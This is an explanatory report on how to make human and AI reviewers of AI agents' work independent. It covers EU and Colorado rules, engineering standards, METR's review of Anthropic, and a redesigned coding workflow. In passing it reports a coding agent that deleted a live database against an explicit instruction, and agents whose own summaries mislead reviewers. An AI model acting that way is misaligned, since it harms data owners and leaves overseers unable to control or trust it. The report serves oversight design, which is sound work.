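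Pistillo and colleagues want governments to ask companies for two numbers. One is the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The other is the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that the responsible people override in decisions the company has reserved for humans. They cite airport screening and US clinical laboratories as precedents. The laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

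The joint miss rate of AI monitors and human reviewers would mostly reflect how well the monitors perform. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. A seeded flaw that the monitors miss will almost never reach a person. To measure how well the reviewers catch flaws, the company would have to put flaws directly into their queue.

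If 5% of those 50 weekly reviews contained a seeded flaw, it would take about 23 years to collect 3,000 flaws that two people had judged separately. If every review contained one, it would still take more than a year, and the reviewers would soon learn to expect a flaw.

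## What independence do laws and safety standards require?

Proving that reviewers rarely fail together takes more seeded errors than most organisations could collect. Laws and safety standards therefore tend to require things an inspector can confirm from records, such as how many people checked a decision, who employs them and whether they had enough time.

### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or identify people by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest aim, because Skitka's students relied too much on their automated aid even though they knew it could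 be wrong.

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by comparing a face or another physical feature with a database. (It does not cover passport gates that only check whether travellers match their own passports.) An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

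The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A legislature has to make that judgement first. A country may therefore drop the second check in police work, even though a false match there can put an innocent person in jail, as it did Robert Williams in Detroit.

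These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That group includes biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

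The Act doesn't define "separately". At a minimum, the word seems to rule out one person comparing the images while a colleague just signs. It leaves open whether the second person may know what the first one decided.

There is a good argument for a strict reading, because Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, and a second person who follows the first does little to prevent one. But the drafters did not explicitly require each person to work without knowing the other's conclusion. The recital, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that the rule should not create unnecessary burden and that recording the two verifications automatically in the system's logs could be enough, though a log of two names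 and times would show only that two people responded, not what the second one knew.

Unless a court or official guidance decides otherwise, many organisations will probably choose the looser reading because it is easier to comply with. The FBI's identification of Brandon Mayfield would arguably have met it, since Green and Massey each examined the prints and confirmed the match. Under this reading, a verifier who knew the first verdict would count as much as a blind one, although the blind one would probably catch more false matches.

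Even under the strict reading, the two people would not be independent of the software. They have to verify an identification it has already made, so both know the result before they start, and both may be looking at the same blurred image. Detroit's settlement with Williams addresses this problem more directly by requiring the police to find other evidence rather than have another person look at the image.

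The EDPS paper on human oversight describes two forms of what it calls the four-eyes principle. In sequential review, the second person checks the first one's decision, which the paper says promotes accountability and reflection. In parallel review, both people judge the case at the same time without knowing what the other decided, which the paper says reduces the influence of the first judgement. An organisation that says it follows the four-eyes principle could be using either form. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it cannot settle what "separately" means.

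The paper also describes pressure that can affect every reviewer in an organisation. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In experiments, 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Two advisers under such a manager in Poland could both have had the authority that the AI Act requires and been equally afraid to use it.

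The paper includes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate overseers or limit their terms so that they don't become too close to the organisation they oversee. The supervisor cautions that this may not work if the organisation's own norms are biased, because each new overseer would come under the same pressure.

### Colorado's presumption

The supervisor also recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Colorado has adopted a similar presumption with a trigger that is easier to check.

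On 19 November 2026, the state's attorney general adopted rules for a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains what the rules mean for recruiters. If software gives a job applicant a score, rank or recommendation, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the state presumes that the software's output materially influenced the decision.

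The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. It also helps if the employer has sometimes decided against the software. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review, which it could not do if the manager just hired the top name on the list.

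It makes sense to presume influence rather than ask about it. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment usually followed the agent but rarely mentioned it afterwards, and a recruiter could just as sincerely deny that a score had any effect.

The rebuttal has a similar weakness because a hiring manager's notes, like those analysts' written reasons, might look more independent than they are. An employer could also overrule the software in a few unimportant cases to create a record of disagreement.

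The presumption may encourage blind review. An employer who hid the score until the manager had recorded a decision would arguably fall outside the presumption, because nobody would have seen the score before or during the decision. But the manager would still not be independent if the software had already chosen which candidates to put forward.

Rejected applicants can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it. This keeps the software from influencing the reviewer, but a colleague's decision still can, because the reviewer knows from the request that somebody has already rejected the applicant.

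The rules have limited force for now. They are adopted but not yet final, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, after giving employers 60 days to fix a violation. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a piece of software, not whether the employer discriminated. It also concerns a single reviewer's dependence on AI and doesn't address whether two reviewers depend on each other.

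### Older definitions of independence

Engineering standards define independence more precisely, mostly for people who check other people's work. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. It distinguishes three kinds of independence.

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem.
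- Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test and how, and report their findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control their budget.

A technically independent reviewer of the deletion script would work out for themselves which customers have left, instead of starting from the agent's plan, and would probably ask why the script includes people who pay every month. Managerial and financial independence would not help them notice the mistake, but would make it harder for anyone to stop them from looking for it or reporting it.

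IEEE 1012 also covers shared tools, which can lead developers and checkers to miss the same errors. The AI rules leave this out. Under IEEE 1012, independent checkers normally use their own tools. If a separate tool would cost too much, they may share the developers' tool, but they must first test it for faults that could hide errors in the system. Under a similar rule for AI, two reviewers who use the same AI assistant would have to find out which errors it tends to miss.

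IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment such as automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants, requires assessors to be more independent as the possible harm increases. The table shows who may assess whether the equipment is safe enough.

| Worst likely consequence | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
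| Several deaths | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

An independent person is someone who did not do the work they are assessing and is not directly responsible for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources, although a large company may use one of its own units if that unit is separate enough.

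This scale is useful because it doesn't require an outside firm for every minor decision. But it measures only organisational separation, so an assessor from another company can still read the same misleading summary as everyone else.

IEC 61508 requires engineers who install two sensors as backups for each other to allow for the chance that one cause disables both. Its guidance gives values of β, the share of failures with a common cause, from about 0.5% to 10%, depending partly on how separate and how different the components are. The standard has no equivalent calculation for two human assessors.

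Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In Minuteman missile control centres, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

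The two-person rule protects against one person who is malicious, unstable or careless, but does little to prevent a mistake that both people share, such as believing a forged order. It also requires them to watch each other, which is the opposite of blind review. A software team could sensibly copy the rule to guard against an employee sabotaging its customer records, but if it is worried that everyone will misunderstand "customers who have left", it needs reviewers who interpret the phrase separately.

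The next table compares the rules that involve more than one person.

| Rule | May the second person know the first one's conclusion? | May both rely on the same material? | May both answer to the same project manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE 1012, with all three kinds of independence | Yes | In part, but the checker does a separate analysis | No |
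| IEC 61508, when very many people could die | Yes | Yes | No |
| US two-person rule for nuclear weapons | Yes, they must watch each other | Yes | Yes |

None of these rules clearly requires blind review, which the FBI's later rules require for matches based on a single fingerprint. Nor does any of them require an organisation to measure how often its two people miss the same error.

### METR's review of Anthropic

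Outside reviews of AI companies have depended largely on what the companies agree to. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on the risks from its own models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the part on misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some details but none of its conclusions.

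METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. However, Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

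The review was valuable because the reviewers reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's for different reasons, and because they criticised a company that could have blocked publication. But much like an engineer who reads only the agent's summary, they could find weak arguments in the report, but not an incident that Anthropic had failed to notice or write down.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the risk assessment. A reader could count three reviewers (the company's staff, Claude and METR), but all three might have missed a fact that is absent from the report.

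Anthropic didn't use its veto, but when a company can block reviews, the public cannot tell whether it has blocked harsher ones than those published. By the standards of IEEE 1012, METR had some technical independence in this review because it did its own analysis, but it lacked managerial independence because it needed Anthropic's consent to publish.

METR agreed to the review before Anthropic announced better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly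 the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms address the two main weaknesses of the October review, because METR can look for evidence that isn't in the company's report and can publish without permission. The public still sees only part of what METR sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk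 and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough of Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The October review shows that these ties did not prevent serious public criticism, but it can't show whether they affected which questions METR asked. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer who relies on a company's permission has a reason to keep its goodwill.

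A law could remove that reliance. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of 4 December 2026, it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Two other proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up government evaluations of advanced AI, but neither has become law.

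Government evaluators would not need the company's permission to work in its offices, but they would still get much of their information from its employees and records. After years there, they might also come to share the company's assumptions. Laux's proposal to rotate overseers would help with that, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

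## What would genuine independence require in practice?

A software team has to make its reviewers independent of one another even though they share an office, a manager and a set of tools, because it can't call in government evaluators to check a deletion script. Each thing the reviewers share needs its own remedy.

### Eight conditions for independent review

| Condition | Shared cause it removes | Main cost | Best support so far |
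|---|---|---|---|
| Different people at different checkpoints | One person's mistaken belief, tiredness or commitment to an earlier approval | A second person's time | Experiments and field records |
| No sight of earlier verdicts before judging | Deference to whoever judged first | Repeated work | Experiments and field records, with mixed results |
| Evidence from outside the AI's own account | A misleading summary | Building another way to see the result | Interviews, and a test on an AI reviewer |
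| Different methods, tools and training | The blind spots of one method | Finding people with other skills | Theory and partial experiments |
| Separate incentives and reporting lines | A deadline or manager that rewards approval | Another team's time | Reasoning and individual cases |
| Individual accountability | Each reviewer relying on the other | Record-keeping, and a risk of surveillance | Experiments, mostly on students |
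| Time and authority to refuse | Haste and fear of objecting | Slower releases | Field observation |
| A rule for settling disagreements | Pressure to give way to a colleague | Delays and false alarms | Field records |

The last column concerns each condition alone, so it can't show how close to independence reviewers would come if an organisation met all eight.

Software can enforce the first condition by refusing an approval from anyone who has already given one. GitHub refuses a merge approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change, and a team could stop whoever approved the plan from approving the script's run on live data. In the fingerprint retest, a different examiner would have repeated fewer of the wrong exclusions than the original examiner did. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said they required an extra human review for high-risk changes, but only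 21% said they relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code.

Hiding an earlier verdict from a second reviewer also requires hiding anything that would reveal it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of oversight for agents that work on long tasks, two people reviewed the same annotations, and the second person's materials left out the first one's labels and notes, the final answers and the overall statistics. Someone who knows that the first reviewer approved 95% of cases can guess most of the verdicts. A pull request shows earlier approvals beside the code, so the second reviewer would need to receive the material another way. Blinding prevents copying, but the recent simulation with nurses suggests that it can't make reviewers look more carefully.

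Many reviewers now judge an agent's work by the agent's own account of it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. One skimmed an agent's closing summary to confirm that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Another asked the agent for a diagram of a large pull request and used the diagram to review the code. A team can give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a count of recent payers taken directly from the payment records.

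The best test of this condition used an AI reviewer. Anthropic built auto mode so that the model checking an agent's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added the hidden material back, the checker got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The experiment doesn't show whether people are easier or harder to persuade than a model.

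Keeping a log doesn't meet this condition by itself. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but an independent check of the results was clearly visible in only 4. Companies may have checks they don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that the same system may act and then write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence.

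Using different methods helps because each can reveal errors that the others miss. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. The plan for the deletion script could be correct, and the command could still name the live database instead of the copy. One reviewer should therefore read the code while another checks what it does to the data. Asking two AI agents is a poor substitute because different models often make the same mistakes, though one developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study trusted an answer more when two agents agreed on it.

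Mitchell and colleagues propose role separation, which means that nobody who benefits from having an agent's work approved should oversee that agent. A developer who wants a script finished by Friday fails this test, and so does a teammate with the same deadline. A team can borrow a reviewer from another team with a different manager, but that reviewer needs credit for the time spent reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The support for these measures is mostly reasoning, along with cases such as the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged them from overriding an algorithm.

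Individual accountability is better supported, because participants in the Berlin experiments who expected feedback on their own performance did not loaf. A team can record each reviewer's verdict separately and later show each person what they caught and missed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use them to judge performance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. A team could reduce these risks by sharing each reviewer's results only with that reviewer and whoever runs the checks.

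Reviewers also need enough time to check properly and the power to stop the work. Ghanem suggests comparing how long reviews take with how long reviewers have, and holding drills to see how quickly someone can halt the system. A person without the competence, information or time for the decision "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". Hospital studies show that nurses skip or shorten double checks when they are busy, but they don't show that more time would fix the checks.

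Finally, an objection should stop the work until someone who has not approved any of it looks at the evidence. English breast screening uses arbitration in a similar way, with good results. But in the Mayfield case, when the Spanish police objected, the FBI sent someone to argue that they were wrong.

### Redesigning the coding workflow

In a long session, a developer may answer sixty permission requests and also approve the plan, the automated run and perhaps the merge. The redesign below requires far fewer human decisions. It puts independent reviewers at two points: where the team decides what the request means, and where a mistake becomes hard to undo.

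| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the request | Nobody checks it separately | A colleague from billing defines "customers who have left" before seeing any plan |
| Plan | The developer approves it | The developer compares it with the billing colleague's definition |
| Edits and commands | The developer approves most of them | The agent works freely on a copy of the data, and an AI reviewer screens riskier commands |
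| Automated run | Someone clicks to allow it | It starts by itself, without access to secrets |
| Merge | A colleague may approve the code | A colleague reviews the code |
| Run on live data | The developer answers one more permission request | Another colleague, who has not seen the plan, checks the accounts against the payment records |

The billing colleague might need ten minutes to write one sentence saying who counts as having left and to classify ten example accounts, including one that pays annually and rarely logs in. The developer can test the agent's plan against these examples. A planning tool such as the one in *Waypoint* (2026) could help, because it shows the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria before the developer authorises the work. Ideally, the one-year login rule would appear among the assumptions, but the agent might not recognise it as one, so the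 billing colleague should write the definition first.

The permission requests can be removed because they add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode missed 116, and the human testers refused only 6 of those. If the testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode let through and behaved the same way, 110 would have got through instead of 116. Auto mode also lets agents edit files inside the project without any check, because people can review and reverse the edits using version control, which stores every earlier version of the code.

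Auto mode is not a good enough check for the final run. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone too far, it missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It could easily make the same mistake with the deletion script, since the developer did ask for accounts to be deleted.

The colleague at the last checkpoint could check every selected account with a recent payment, plus a random 50 of the others. If a tenth of those others were selected by mistake, the chance that the sample misses every mistake is 0.5%. If one in a hundred was, the chance is about 60%, so the script should first deactivate the accounts and delete them a month later. The check has to come before the run, since Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment or a changed record "records consent too late".

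Developers seem to want people involved at similar points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code. These preferences don't show that reviewers would catch more problems at those points.

A third independent reviewer is worthwhile at the merge when the code controls who can log in or what they can see. Ghanem recommends that this person form a judgement before reading the agent's reasons. Most other changes need much less review than the deletion script. If a change is easy to undo, the developer and the automatic checks may be enough, as long as somebody sometimes looks again.

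### Blind review of everything or of a sample

Suppose a team merges 1,000 agent-written changes a year, 50 of which are hard to undo. Ten faulty changes get past the first reviewer, including two that are hard to undo. A blind second review takes 20 minutes and catches 60% of the faults the first reviewer missed.

| Which changes get a blind second review | Hours a year | Faulty changes caught | Hard-to-undo ones among them |
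|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 333 | 6 | 1.2 |
| A random 100 | 33 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All 50 that are hard to undo, and a random 50 of the rest | 33 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Random sampling takes a tenth of the time of full review and catches a tenth as many faults, so it is no more efficient. The third policy gives hard-to-undo changes the same protection as full review in a tenth of the time. The FBI made a similar choice when it reserved blind verification for matches that rest on a single fingerprint.

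The 50 random reviews are still useful, because first reviewers don't know which of their decisions someone will check and so have a reason to review each change as if nobody else would. The sample may also reveal a fault that the agent makes repeatedly, which the team can then search for everywhere. But the sample is a poor measure of how many faults remain. Even with 100 random reviews, the team would find no missed fault in more than half of years, so it needs seeded errors to measure how well its reviewers catch faults.

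Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of an agent's actions will catch more errors than asking someone to approve every action. The prediction is untested, but Anthropic's figures make it plausible. An auditor who catches 90% of the dangerous commands they examine would need to examine only about 15% of all commands to match the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught. But an audit after a command has run can only find the damage, so it suits reversible actions.

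Auditors also need records they can follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether reviewers can reconstruct what happened in a sample of completed work, and giving them tools to inspect the logs directly.

### Context, cost and speed

Blinding can withhold useful context. A reviewer who knows nothing about the project may spend an hour discovering that some customers pay annually. The team can avoid much of this by sharing facts and hiding conclusions. The colleague who checks the accounts needs the original request, the payment records and the fact that annual customers exist, but not the login rule or the developer's approval. After recording a verdict, they can see everything else and add a second verdict without erasing the first. Facts and conclusions are sometimes hard to separate. For example, the advice "Look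 at when they last logged in" already contains the agent's mistake, even though it sounds neutral.

Experts are scarce, and many reviewers already lack the expertise for the code they review. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had learned within the past month. The developer had reviewed every line but admitted to not being able to judge Go code well. The redesign needs experts for only a few decisions, and they don't always have to be programmers. Someone from billing is probably better than a senior engineer at telling whether a customer has left. If a company has only one database specialist, its second reviewer will be weaker, and the company should not count the second review as equal to the first.

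Each extra person also creates a handover where information can get lost. In the redesigned workflow, the developer remains responsible from start to finish, and the independent reviewers each answer one question without taking over the work. They could still miss a problem that none of their questions covers. For example, the definition and the list of accounts might both be right while the script also deletes the backups, so somebody still has to read the code as a whole.

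The most serious objection is about speed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that developers stayed in control partly by giving agents only a few tasks at a time. That is harder to sustain now that companies leave agents running for hours.

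Reviewing only the changes that are hard to undo reduces the reviewers' workload, but it still grows as agents produce more. In the example above, 50 such changes take 17 hours a year to review. If agents produce ten times as much work with the same share of hard-to-undo changes, the reviews take 167 hours. The team then has to find more reviewers, make more changes reversible or let the agents wait. For decisions that no person could make in time, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data, Ghanem proposes that people set limits in advance and let the machine take only reversible actions within them.

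### Support for overseers or limits on agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build and use agents wears down the people who oversee them. As an agent does more, its overseers practise the underlying work less and lose track of what is happening, so they are less able to step in when needed. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop if companies train agents on users' approvals. Tired users would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review more superficial.

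Besides role separation, Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Several people would share long or high-stakes oversight in shifts, with enforced breaks, and missing a deliberately planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. These rules work even when the overseer is too tired to notice a problem. They also want agents to finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so that a person can judge related actions together.

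Their position paper draws on research from other fields and doesn't test these measures on people who oversee agents. Judging by the clock test and the mammogram readers, shifts and breaks should help more with watching an agent live than with reading code. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new overseer has to learn the context. Regular work without AI seems easier to justify, since a reviewer who never writes a billing query will eventually struggle to judge one.

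The opposing view is that this effort should go into technical limits on what an agent can do. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction not to change anything. The data was restored from a snapshot, and the company then separated development from live data, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent could only plan. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible.

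For routine commands, technical limits should come first. An agent without a password for the live database can't delete it, even if a tired reviewer clicks "approve". Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their list includes limits on what an agent may do without approval. But they reply that better tools alone can't cure fatigue from long sessions or make up for an overseer's lack of skill.

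Limits don't help when the harmful action looks like the one somebody requested. A script allowed to delete accounts can delete the wrong ones. People can also make mistakes when they set the limits, and those mistakes affect every later action. Ghanem would therefore record each loosening of a limit as a decision by a named person, and it would make sense for an independent reviewer to check it. Teams may not add limits unprompted. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards and tended to approve more actions without close review.

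### Causes that no staffing arrangement removes

Some errors would get past all the reviewers in the redesigned workflow. A billing fault in the payment records would mislead everyone who uses them, and some cases, like Mayfield's fingerprint, may fool most competent people.

The request itself may be wrong. Suppose the company promised customers to keep their data for two years after they left, and everyone involved has forgotten. Each reviewer can correctly confirm that the script does what the company asked without noticing that the request breaks this promise. Ghanem notes that checking work against a specification can't reveal that the specification is wrong, and that only whoever owns the requirement can decide what it should be. The owner can be mistaken too. The reviewers also all know that the agent is usually right, which makes each of them less likely to notice when it isn't.

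For these errors, the team needs new evidence or a way to limit the damage. It could compare the payment records with the company's bank statements, and run the script on 20 accounts before running it on thousands. It could also email every affected customer during the month between deactivation and deletion. Some won't read the message, but those who are still paying know they haven't left, even if the records are wrong.
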